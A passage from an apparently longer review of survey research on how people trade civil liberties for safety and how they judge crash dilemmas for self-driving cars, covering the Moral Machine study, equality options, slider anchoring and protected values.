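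A separate estimate, based on week-to-week changes in local deaths, is 10.5 points for the same rise in worry. Both estimates are large compared with the 22-point gap between Chinese and American respondents in the longer survey. A substantial rise in worry would move Americans much of the way towards the Chinese answers, so the gap is not clear evidence of a difference between a culture that values order and one that values liberty. Worry is unlikely to explain the Chinese answers, because China had contained its outbreak by then. Chinese respondents may have trusted the measures more, or been reluctant to criticise them in a survey. The researchers left out some questions about democracy in China because of their sensitivity.

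A weakness of the experiment is that the screens both frightened people and explained why restrictions work. A respondent may have become more willing to accept phone tracking because the danger seemed greater or because the policy seemed more useful. In a footnote to the working paper, Alsan and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond to the perceived effectiveness of restrictions. Oddly, the rise in worry had no detectable effect on answers about closing borders, staying at home or arresting people, even though social distancing was the measure the screens explained.

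Willingness to trade freedom for safety also fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worries declined. Throughout the following months, though, more worried people remained more willing, by a fairly constant margin. Stable personal thresholds would produce this pattern as the danger changed. A machine given the average answer from March would have misrepresented the public by June, but a rule that tied restrictions to the level of danger could have fitted both months.

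### Whether civil liberties are sacred

Some philosophers and social scientists regard civil liberties as *sacred values*, goods that people should not trade for other goods or even compare with them. Alsan and colleagues found that people were highly willing to trade liberties for safety, and they conclude that many citizens, even in liberal democracies, do not see liberties this way. In the working paper, they add that people choose "interior solutions", an economist's term for choosing some of each good instead of all of one.

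People who said yes do not treat their freedom as an absolute limit, since someone who would never accept a restriction on it, whatever the benefit, should not agree that she is willing to sacrifice it for public health. But a yes does not show how much a person values freedom for itself. Anna, who would accept the police device only if it saved 50 lives, would say yes in a pandemic that threatened thousands, and so would someone whose threshold was 1,000. In the model that Alsan and colleagues use, a person likewise gives up a liberty once the risk she perceives exceeds her threshold, and the researchers say that they do not try to separate a change in perceived risk from a change in the threshold.

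What a trade-off reveals about someone's values also depends on what is being exchanged. Belle and Cantarelli (2022), in *Your Money, Your Life, or Your Freedom?*, describe a distinction between "tragic" trade-offs, which set one sacred good against another, and "taboo" ones, which set a sacred good against something like money. Giving up liberty to save lives is a tragic trade-off. Someone who holds both sacred must still sacrifice one, so choosing lives does not show that liberty isn't sacred to her. Giving up liberty for a tax cut would be better evidence of that. The pandemic statements also referred to "a crisis like the current one", and people may tolerate a temporary suspension of rights that they would never give up permanently.

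Some people may also treat liberties as limits. In the working paper, about 40% of Americans were not willing to sacrifice their own rights, but the questionnaire could not distinguish firm refusal from mild reluctance. Even with the slider, respondents could not indicate that saving all 100 lives would not be enough. Other research provides some evidence of firm refusals. In a laboratory experiment, *Preferences for privacy and security*, most students gave up a moderate amount of privacy for a moderate gain in security, but a sizeable minority chose nearly all of one or the other.

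Another test is to tell people that a restriction violates their constitution. If they regarded constitutional rights as untouchable, their support for the restriction should collapse. *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis* (Chilton, Cope and colleagues, 2023) examined this during the pandemic and concluded that constitutional considerations may do little to make the public push governments for restraint. In China, hearing that experts thought the policies unconstitutional even increased support for several of them. This counts against the idea that most people treat whatever their constitution protects as an absolute limit. It is weaker evidence about moral values, because a person can care about free movement without caring what a constitution says about it.

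Many people would probably give up some liberties to save lives in an emergency, while a minority probably would not. It is unclear how highly those willing to give up liberties value liberty for its own sake.

### Terrorism and beliefs about effectiveness

Before the pandemic, most of this research concerned terrorism. In *Trade-offs between civil liberties and national security*, Finkelstein, Mansfield and colleagues (2017) ran a discrete choice experiment with a national sample of American adults to measure how far they would accept policies that restrict civil liberties in return for a lower risk of an attack like September 11, 2001. Liberals, moderates and conservatives were all willing to make such trades, but liberals cared more than conservatives about losing civil liberties.

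Two of these researchers, Carol Mansfield and Brent Rowe, also co-wrote a report on a national survey of more than 1,500 people, summarised by RTI International, a research institute. Respondents chose between combinations of five policies: higher taxes to fund counterterrorism, government access to personal information, screening by race, ethnicity or citizenship, jailing suspects without trial, and harsh interrogation. Most people preferred something between a ban and unlimited power, such as access to personal data with a judge's approval or detention for no more than six months. The survey also allowed for absolute refusals, and a third of respondents said that no circumstances would make harsh interrogation of US citizens acceptable. The share was half among liberals and 23% among conservatives.

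The trade-off rates for data access differ just as sharply. The average respondent would accept unlimited government access to personal information if it prevented 979 deaths from terrorism over ten years, while conservatives required at most 286. As compensation for that access, the average respondent wanted about $3,000 in lower taxes over ten years, and conservatives wanted $714.

Dividing dollars by deaths gives about $3 per death prevented for the average respondent and $2.50 for conservatives. The groups trade money for lives at similar rates and differ mainly in how bad they find the data access. But if more than 200 million American adults each paid $3, the total would be over $600 million per death, about a hundred times the 6.2 million euros that Schoeters and colleagues estimated for a road death. Respondents may dread terrorism far more than crashes, or they may have paid little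 attention to whether a policy prevented hundreds of deaths or thousands. Rowe advises caution about the specific numbers.

It would be natural to conclude that conservatives value privacy less. Yet Finkelstein and colleagues found that liberals were also more likely to think that security policies do not work and that governments will abuse them, and that they saw a smaller threat of terrorism. These are beliefs about facts, and they are enough to produce different trade-off rates. The earlier formula for Anna and Ben needs one addition, since people may not believe that a policy will save as many lives as the survey claims:

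promised lives needed = (intrinsic weight + lives lost through abuse) / share of the promise believed

Suppose Eve and Frank both consider the loss of privacy in itself as bad as 200 deaths. Frank trusts the official forecast completely and expects abuse to do as much harm as 86 deaths, so he would accept the programme only if it were forecast to save at least 286 lives. Eve expects it to save only half as many people as forecast and abuse to do as much harm as 290 deaths, so her threshold is (200 + 290) / 0.5 = 980 lives. Their answers are as far apart as those of the conservatives and the average respondent in the survey, although they value privacy equally. With other invented numbers, the whole gap could come from values. The real gap probably comes from both values and expectations, and we can't tell from the rates alone how much each contributes.

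*Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism*, a 2016 experiment, varied the level of the terrorist threat, the invasiveness of the government's response, and whether the terrorism was domestic or transnational. A greater threat made people more willing to accept cuts in civil liberties only when the terrorism was transnational and they thought the policies would prevent attacks. The attackers' origin should not have mattered if respondents were simply trading liberty for lives at a fixed rate. They may have expected measures against domestic terrorists to affect them, but measures against foreign terrorists to affect other people.

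Trust in government has a similar influence. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* reports on a national survey conducted shortly after the September 11 attacks. Americans who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but those with little trust in government were less willing to trade liberties away, however threatened they felt. Like Ben, they might be persuaded by independent oversight, but probably not by more frightening information.

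A survey about restricting human driving once automated cars are safer would have the same problem, because the question would present the cars' safety as a fact. A respondent who doubted it would reject the restriction, and researchers could mistake her doubt for a belief that people have a right to drive. To tell these apart, they could also ask how many crashes she expects automated cars to cause.

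### The length of a lockdown

Belle and Cantarelli tried to separate how much people mind losing freedom from how much they mind the side effects of losing it. Between 28 April and 8 May 2020, near the end of Italy's first lockdown phase, they showed 1,500 Italian adults four pairs of situations each, and respondents had to pick one situation from each pair. The situations differed in the share of deaths avoided in the respondent's region (25, 50 or 75%), the loss of monthly income (25, 50 or 75%) and the length of the lockdown (one, two or three months).

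Deaths and income both had strong effects. Raising the share of deaths avoided from 50% to 75% increased the odds that people would choose a situation by 45%, and reducing the income loss from 50% to 25% increased them by 59%. The length of the lockdown had little effect. One month was no more attractive than two, and a third month lowered the odds by 8%, which was borderline statistically significant. Raising the share of deaths avoided by only about 5 percentage points would offset the third month.

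The experiment measured how much a somewhat longer lockdown bothered people who were already living under one. Their choices don't show that Italians cared little about freedom, because every situation included at least a month of lockdown and respondents could never choose to have none. Some may have objected to being locked down at all and seen little difference between two months and three. Someone who considered any lockdown illegitimate would have wanted to reject both situations. Forced to choose, she would have had to decide based on deaths and income, and the researchers would have recorded her as indifferent to freedom.

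Belle and Cantarelli also conclude that Italian respondents valued income more than lives, but their study gives little support to this claim. Avoiding a percentage point of income loss counted 1.24 times as much as avoiding a percentage point of deaths, and the ratio rose to 1.97 at higher losses. These ratios compare a percentage of one's own pay with a percentage of deaths in a region, and they would have been different if the survey had used euros and numbers of people. A quarter of the deaths is many more people in a badly affected region than in one the virus had mostly spared, so if respondents were weighing lives, each percentage point of deaths avoided should have counted for more where the toll was higher. Belle and Cantarelli found no significant difference between regions with high and low mortality, which suggests that respondents reacted to the percentages without thinking much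 about how many people they stood for.

### Concrete settings

Abstract words such as "liberty" leave respondents to imagine what they would lose. RAND Europe's *Security at what cost?* describes choice experiments on three specific situations: a passport application, a train journey and a visit to a large public event. Each option had advantages and disadvantages. Unlike Belle and Cantarelli's respondents, participants could also reject a new security measure altogether by saying that they preferred the status quo.

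According to the full report, RAND wanted to inform policymakers about "individuals' true preferences" at a time when debate over identity cards, biometric passports and the police DNA database was mostly adversarial. Asking about specific settings makes the answers easier to interpret but harder to reduce to one true preference for privacy over security. A traveller might accept a bag search at the station because it ends when she boards the train, yet object to fingerprints in a passport because the government could keep them for decades. Her answers would imply different trade-off rates without being inconsistent. At the station she may be thinking mainly about the queue, so a designer should hesitate to apply a rate from rail travel to a camera network or a car that records where its owner drives.

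### Why some groups give up less

These surveys are most useful for comparing groups, because a quirk in the question that affects everyone equally cannot explain why groups answer differently. In the longer survey by Alsan and colleagues, people in the bottom quarter of the income distribution were 14 percentage points less willing to sacrifice their rights than those in the top quarter. People without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans. The gaps for disadvantaged groups remained after the researchers accounted for how worried people were about their health.

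The causes are harder to establish. Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans' views may reflect a long struggle for equal rights and a lack of other routes to political power, such as lobbying and donations. In the working paper, they proposed that the ability to sacrifice rights in a crisis resembles a "luxury good", because richer people can give up rights more easily. If so, poorer people might not value liberty more for its own sake, but might have more to lose without it. Distrust of the government could also produce this pattern, as could the income people would lose by staying at home if they cannot work there.

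Other comparisons also point to trust and experience. Respondents whose party was in power were 4 points more willing to give up rights. An election seems unlikely to change how much people value liberty in itself, but it can easily change what they expect a government to do with new powers. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were much less willing to give up rights than other South Koreans. They may value freedom more because they know life without it, or they may think governments rarely give back the powers they take.

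Alsan and colleagues found that answers to their questions correlated with real choices, such as whether to give $1,000 of the researchers' money to organisations that defend privacy or press freedom. This is good evidence that respondents meant what they said, but their choices do not reveal their motives either, since someone can support such an organisation out of principle or from fear of surveillance. The privacy experiment reveals more about motives. Students who chose high security reacted to losses they had suffered themselves, whereas those who chose high privacy reacted to losses suffered by others.

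Belle and Cantarelli acknowledge that their design cannot explain how people formed their preferences. They say people might calculate costs and benefits, or might follow rules about what is appropriate for someone like them in a crisis. An Italian who weighed deaths against income could have picked the same situation in all four pairs as one who thought a good citizen accepts whatever saves the most lives.

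## Crash dilemmas and the effect of how the question is put

Crash dilemmas for self-driving cars are well suited to one of the tests described earlier, which compares answers across question formats. Several teams have reworded, redrawn and reframed these dilemmas since the online game Moral Machine attracted worldwide attention.

### The Moral Machine

In a typical dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred, with 13 dilemmas to a session. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

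The software built the dilemmas from nine features. One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve focused on six features, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. A dilemma about age might set two girls against two elderly women. For each dilemma, the software also randomly chose which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million dilemmas possible, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

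Awad and colleagues calculated an *average marginal component effect* for each feature, which is how much more often players spared characters with one version of the feature than characters with the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Suppose players spare the young in 85% of dilemmas where the young are crossing legally and in 65% where they are jaywalking. If the two situations are equally common, players spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%, so the effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The actual effect for age was 0.49, so players spared the younger group in about three dilemmas out of four.

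Very different populations can produce the same effect of 0.50, which is the difference between saving the young 75% of the time and saving the old 25% of the time. Every player might save the young three times out of four. Or half the players might always save the young, while the other half ignore age, decide on other grounds and so save the young half the time. In the second population, half the public wants a car that ignores age, but the figure of 0.50 doesn't show this.

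Players' strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for saving pedestrians who were crossing legally. Social status, fitness and gender had smaller but clear effects, favouring executives over homeless people, athletes over overweight people, and women over men. Players had weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

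These preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster, and found that the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern one. Players from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. The players were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. In an early check on the effect of format, they found the same three clusters among players who had looked only at the pictures and never opened the written descriptions.

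### An option to treat people equally

The game gave players no way to indicate that a person's gender or status should make no difference. They had to save one group or the other, even if they agreed with an official German ethics commission, which had proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should never distinguish between people by such personal features.

To test how much the available answers affect people's choices, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country. They asked about one feature at a time. A random half of the respondents had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. Of those without this third option, 87.7% chose to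 save the women, but 97.9% of those who had it took it. Equality was also the most common answer on age, fitness, status, lawfulness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, and the only exception was the number of lives.

Because people were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, the two groups should have similar views. Only 2.1% of the second group chose anything other than equality, so at least 85% of people must be willing to save the women if they have to choose, yet prefer a car that ignores gender. These preferences are consistent, because someone who has to choose between two groups that differ only in gender may fall back on a slight leaning or the old convention of "women and children first", as another person might toss a coin.

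The Moral Machine results fit this explanation. Bigman and Gray regard their forced-choice answers as a close match to the game's, and the direction is the same. But the effect of gender was weak in the game, where it competed with other features, and very large when the question was only about gender. The 87.7% measures how many people lean towards women, not how strongly. In the choice model described earlier, a share of 88% corresponds to a difference in value of about 2, so a researcher with only these forced answers would report a substantial weight for being a woman.

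Bigman and Gray anticipated the objection that "treat equally" sounds pleasant because it does not mention killing. In a second study, they replaced that option with one saying that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities of the 843 Americans, drawn from an online panel, still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted it to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

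In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made its decisions only from features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. This is good evidence that people reject the second car as a whole, but weaker evidence about how they view each personal feature it considers. A respondent who wanted cars to protect children but strongly objected to protecting executives could not choose a car that did one without the other, and probably chose the first.

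Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made players choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wants racist cars. The example is persuasive because almost everyone already rejects choosing by race, but many people think it is fair to give a child priority over an 80-year-old who has already had a long life. A preference for the young, unlike a racial bias, could therefore be a considered moral view.

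### The missing word and the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options of the first study but not in the third, the equality option, which could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. They add that even the milder rewording in the second study lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

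The size of that fall is hard to interpret because Bigman and Gray recruited participants for the two studies from different online panels, and only the first sample was roughly representative. Some of the difference may come from the people rather than the wording. On gender, the fall was only about 5 points. The wording may well explain why a narrow majority on lawfulness reversed, but it cannot explain why more than nine in ten people want a car to ignore gender.

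Awad and colleagues also argue that players who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for instance by always saving the larger group, and that if millions had done so, age would have come out at the bottom of the list. That is true if nearly everyone had ignored age. But as the example with the two halves shows, the effect could still have been 0.50 if half of the players had ignored it.

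Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the game. After 13 dilemmas, players could volunteer to explain their decisions, and those who did saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Players who thought that age should not count could put the slider in the middle, without being swayed by wording about killing or equality. The researchers analysed the final positions for 585,531 players. Most players still showed the strong preferences from the dilemmas, favouring humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly differed only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas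 but wanted to treat everyone alike on the slider.

However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. People who start from a suggested number often move too little from it, as in the experiment with social security numbers. Only two dilemmas in a session focused on age, so someone who happened to save the young both times might have found the slider far to one side and moved it only part of the way back to the middle. A wish to appear consistent would have had the same effect.

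Awad and colleagues note that more than 99% of these players moved at least one slider, but that figure includes anyone who moved only one of the nine. The number who moved a particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two thirds of players left one of the sliders at the software's estimate. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the players who had moved it, and found a similar pattern. This analysis could still include players who moved the slider too little.

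The social status result suggests that the pull of the starting positions was limited. Those sliders must have started, on average, on the side of the high-status characters, and players moved them back to the middle. People evidently corrected the software's estimate when it embarrassed them, but someone with only a vague view on age would have had less reason to do so. The sliders are thus fairly good evidence that many people want cars to favour the young, but poor evidence of how many do or how strongly. Starting the sliders at random positions would have resolved this uncertainty.

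The studies still disagree about children. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the Moral Machine players favoured the young on both the dilemmas and the sliders. The samples differ as well as the questions, and people who seek out a game about whom to kill may be more comfortable ranking lives than people who answer a general survey. According to Awad and colleagues, the methods may pick up different parts of a single, stable set of preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled.

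### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Asking what a car should do can also mean asking what is morally right, what people would buy or what the law should require. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about all three across six online surveys.

In the first survey, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved, reaching about the level in the first survey.

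In the third survey, participants imagined riding in the car with another person, in some cases a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice somewhat above the midpoint of the morality scale. When they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and their relative to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between several ways of programming the car. The program that would kill the passenger to save ten people typically received 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

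The moral answers may still have been sincere. Most people sincerely believe it would be better to give more to charity than they do, even though they don't act on that belief. Respondents may also want a rule for everyone that they would not follow alone, like the speeders who favour limiters. Bonnefon and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted by the car that protects its owner.

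That explanation is incomplete, because people did not welcome a law that would bind everyone. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, average agreement with enforcing it by law was only about 40 out of 100. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Some respondents may have distrusted the government, and others may have thought that the law should not demand a sacrifice they would admire if it were voluntary. So the same people can judge that saving the most lives is moral, yet not want to buy a car that does so or have the law require it. All of these answers are hypothetical, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that attitudes to such a new issue may change.

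### Whose life is at stake

If respondents are stating an impartial moral view, their answers should not depend on whether they imagine being the passenger or the pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments that tested this with about 1,400 people in Germany. The researchers randomly assigned each person the role of passenger, pedestrian or uninvolved observer. Participants saw sketches, drawn from above, of an unavoidable accident and had 15 seconds to decide whom the car should sacrifice.

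The imagined role made a large difference. In every experiment, people who imagined being the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people who imagined being the passenger were the least willing. The gap remained even when the choice was between ten lives and one. Because the roles were assigned at random, a difference in moral outlook between the groups cannot explain the gap. The obvious cause is a tendency to protect oneself.

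In all three roles, participants were still more likely to save a group when it contained more people, and majorities of both passengers and pedestrians sacrificed themselves for a larger group once that group was large enough. With one life on each side, observers mostly preferred to protect the pedestrian, but they switched to protecting the passengers when there were more passengers than pedestrians. The German commission's guidelines are stricter and prohibit a car from sacrificing people who did not create the risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who did.

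Participants may have offered to sacrifice themselves only because it looks noble. To check, Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which 1,380 people imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. One group answered directly, and 41.0% agreed that the car should kill the five passengers to save the pedestrian. The others answered in a way that kept their view secret. They read the same statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, rather than both or neither.

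Nobody can work out an individual's opinion from such an answer, but researchers can work out the total. About 15.8% of Germans have a birthday in those two months. If 40% of participants want the car to save them, the share who answer "both or neither" should be

0.40 × 0.158 + 0.60 × 0.842 ≈ 0.57

Working backwards through this calculation from the observed share, the researchers estimated 40.1%, almost the same as with the direct question. The technique can detect answers shaped by embarrassment. In an earlier study on hand-washing during the pandemic, it reduced the share who claimed to wash properly from 94.5% to 78.1%. The 60% who said they would sacrifice themselves were therefore probably not trying to impress the researchers, but they may still have overestimated their own willingness, which secrecy would not correct.

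### Drawings, animations and films

Most of these studies used short texts or simple pictures. Critics have long suspected that people would judge differently if the scene looked real. Two recent studies support this, although judgments shifted in different directions in the two studies.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed traffic scenes to 103 students as black-and-white drawings and to another 101 as colour 3D animations. The students rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations were to the car's decision, such as physical harm, the pedestrian's own responsibility and damage to the car. In one low-risk scene, students who saw the drawing rated damage to the car (3.81) above physical harm to people (2.66), while those who saw the animation rated harm (3.38) above damage to the car (3.11). A designer using these ratings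 to rank the two considerations for that scene would get a different order depending on the format.

Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned to reduce overall harm. But people who saw the animations also gave higher ratings to social status and the pedestrian's moral responsibility, which fit that label less well. Another explanation is that the animations looked more dangerous. Among people who saw the drawings, 60% recognised the low-risk scenes as low-risk, compared with 50% of those who saw the animations. People who expect someone to get hurt will think harm is more relevant, even if their values are the same. The two groups also took part about a year apart, and people were not randomly assigned to them, so other differences could have contributed. In the scenes designed to be dangerous, both groups gave physical harm the highest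 rating, at 4.54 and 4.63.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied human drivers in ordinary traffic. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is taking a child to school and reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and either arrives safely or has a minor collision. About half of the 457 professional ethicists in the final sample read such stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated films. Both groups rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

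| | Text | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver / bad driver | 5.01 / 3.95 | 5.97 / 2.25 |
| Obeys the rule / breaks it | 3.79 / 5.17 | 4.94 / 3.28 |
| No collision / collision | 5.47 / 3.50 | 4.18 / 4.05 |

The driver's character mattered in both formats, but more than three times as much on film as in text. Outcomes mattered only in text. Readers preferred the driver who broke the traffic rule, while viewers preferred the one who obeyed it. Ethicists showed this reversal, which suggests that moral training does not make people immune to the effect of format.

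Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the readers' preference for rule-breaking. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample did not find it, so it may not replicate. The films opened with striking scenes of cruelty or care, which may have drawn attention away from a minor collision. When the researchers later showed films on a 360-degree screen to 146 students, character again had the largest effect, but rules and outcomes also had effects in the expected directions.

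The two studies do not support a general rule that realism makes people care more about consequences. The animations seem to have increased concern about harm, while the films reduced the effect of a collision to almost nothing. Cecchini and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison of text, video and virtual reality that found no significant difference in decisions about whom to sacrifice. A format probably affects judgements through what it makes vivid, such as a pedestrian's body or a parent's cruelty.

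### Making the programmers visible

In the Moral Machine, the car seems to act on its own, and the engineers who would have to write its rule are never mentioned. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether mentioning them changes people's judgements. They randomly assigned 1,002 American adults to four versions of a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. All four will die unless someone diverts the train, but diverting it will kill one miner on a side track. Participants judged whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

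| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the human repairman and the robot similarly. When the story mentioned the robot's engineers, support for diverting the train, measured by asking what should happen, was 10 to 13 points lower than for the robot alone. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Support was only 5 and 8 points lower than for the repairman, and those differences could be due to chance. The safest reading is that people judge a robot more strictly when reminded that someone programmed it. It is less clear whether they hold engineers to a stricter standard than a person on the spot.

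The reminder gave participants no new facts about the accident, and anyone who thinks about it knows that somebody must have programmed a robot. Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why it might matter. People may forgive a repairman for one tragic decision but object to an engineer writing a rule for every future accident. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. The main point of 7.6% of written explanations about the plain robot was that robots lack moral agency, compared with 12.4% for the programmed one. A language model sorted these explanations into themes, and Chen and Xie treat the result as exploratory.

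This effect probably explains little of the dispute about equality, even though Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be *programmed* and Moral Machine players said what the car should *do*. Both halves of Bigman and Gray's first sample read about programming, and the half without an equality option still discriminated in the same directions as the players, so the difference came from the extra option.

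### Preferences that survive a change of format

The three ways of asking about crash dilemmas agree on some features and not on others.

| Preference | Moral Machine dilemmas | With an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | Not asked | Strong |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Most common answer | Strong |
| Young over old | Strong | About 80% chose equality | Strong |
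| Law-abiding over law-breaking | Moderate | Depended on the wording | Strong |
| High status over low | Clear | Large majority for equality | Equality |
| Fit over unfit | Weak | Large majority for equality | Equality |
| Women over men | Weak | Over 90% for equality | Equality |

The preference for saving more lives is the one people most plausibly hold regardless of how the question is put. It persisted when respondents were given an equality option, when their role changed and when programmers were mentioned, and it grew with the number of lives. Its strength, however, depended on the question. The share willing to sacrifice one person for several varied with the respondent's role and the description of the machine, and the preference nearly disappeared when people were asked what they planned to buy. A designer could reasonably say that the public wants cars to save more people when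 all else is equal, but not that it considers five pedestrians worth a specific number of passengers.

People showed preferences by gender, fitness and status when they had to choose, but these preferences mostly vanished when people could refuse to discriminate. The forced answers may still reveal something real, such as an unconscious bias against homeless people. But if people disown a bias when they notice it, it isn't a moral value in the sense of something they offer as a reason, and treating it as one would build the bias into the machine.

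The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers is weak and depends heavily on whether respondents imagine themselves as the pedestrian or the passenger. The preference for sparing the law-abiding is more robust but harder to interpret. Some people may think that jaywalkers have accepted the risk and deserve less protection, while others may want cars to behave predictably around people who follow the rules. Awad and colleagues found that players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because rule-breaking is more common there.

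The question formats disagree most about children, which is also where a policymaker might most want an answer. Tens of millions of decisions have already made the game's statistical error tiny, so adding more players would not help. A better test would randomly assign people in one representative sample to different versions of the age question. Some versions would include an option stating plainly that the car will kill without regard to age, and others would use sliders that start in random positions. If most people still chose to ignore age when the option was that blunt, it would be hard to dismiss their choice as an effect of pleasant wording.

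## When people refuse to trade or ignore the amounts

Someone who says that cars should ignore a pedestrian's age has still answered the question. Other respondents refuse to make the trade. Dan, for example, would not accept the remote police device however many lives it saved. Others name the same price for ten lives as for ten thousand. A researcher cannot calculate a meaningful trade-off rate from these last two kinds of answer, even if they reflect a moral value.

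### Protected values

In a 1997 paper, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term *protected values* for values that people say they would not give up for any benefit, especially money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock writes about *sacred values*, the idea that Alsan and colleagues tested on civil liberties. Sacred values need not be religious. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, includes flags and national holidays among the things communities treat as sacred.

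Refusing every offer is the clearest sign that a person treats a value as a limit, because someone who only gave it a large weight would accept a large enough offer. Baron and Spranca expected people with protected values to ignore the size of the harm as well. In one of their examples, such a person thinks a single act that wipes out one species is as bad as a single act that wipes out a hundred.

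Tetlock and his colleagues showed that people can object even to someone who considers the exchange. Participants in one experiment read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Respondents given a survey card that sets lives against money therefore have to consider an exchange that some of them think a decent person would not consider.

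### Protest and second thoughts

Economists call a refusal a *protest answer* when someone refuses because they disbelieve the scenario or resent the question. They often leave these answers out of the calculation, which is sensible if the protesters' real valuations are unknown. But a careless analyst will also leave out Dan's answer and report that everyone in the sample was willing to trade.

An online survey on robot ethics, with 826 participants, shows that a refusal can be misleading when the question is about a machine. The survey asked whether an automated train should turn onto a side track, killing one person instead of five. Only 37% said yes, compared with about 90% in an earlier study in which a human bystander made the same choice. These percentages alone don't show that many people hold a rule against machines choosing whom to kill.

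But participants also had to write a reason or endorse someone else's, and many of the most popular reasons did not address the number of deaths. Some participants assumed that the train could stop, or insisted that its designers should have made sure it could. Others blamed the people on the tracks, and some said that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics. Participants could choose a neutral option, but some who thought the train should stop ticked "no" instead. They could also see the reasons others had given, so a few popular ones may have spread. Still, it is reasonable to ask engineers for better brakes, though that request does not show whether a participant thinks one death is better than five.

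People also evade the question in this way when it is about a human instead of a machine. In a smaller survey about a human bystander, 36 of 73 people said yes for a reason that assumed nobody had to die. None of the reasons in that survey blamed the victims, but the two surveys are hard to compare because they drew on different people.

A refusal may also be sincere and still give way when the stakes rise. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people who had called a value absolute made exceptions after thinking about counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. Someone who says no convenience is worth a life may still drive to the cinema, despite the small risk of killing someone on the way. People may say "never" to express how strongly they feel, or because they have not yet tested the rule on hard cases. To find out which, researchers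 have to make offers far beyond the realistic range and ask people to think about them.

### Prices that stay the same

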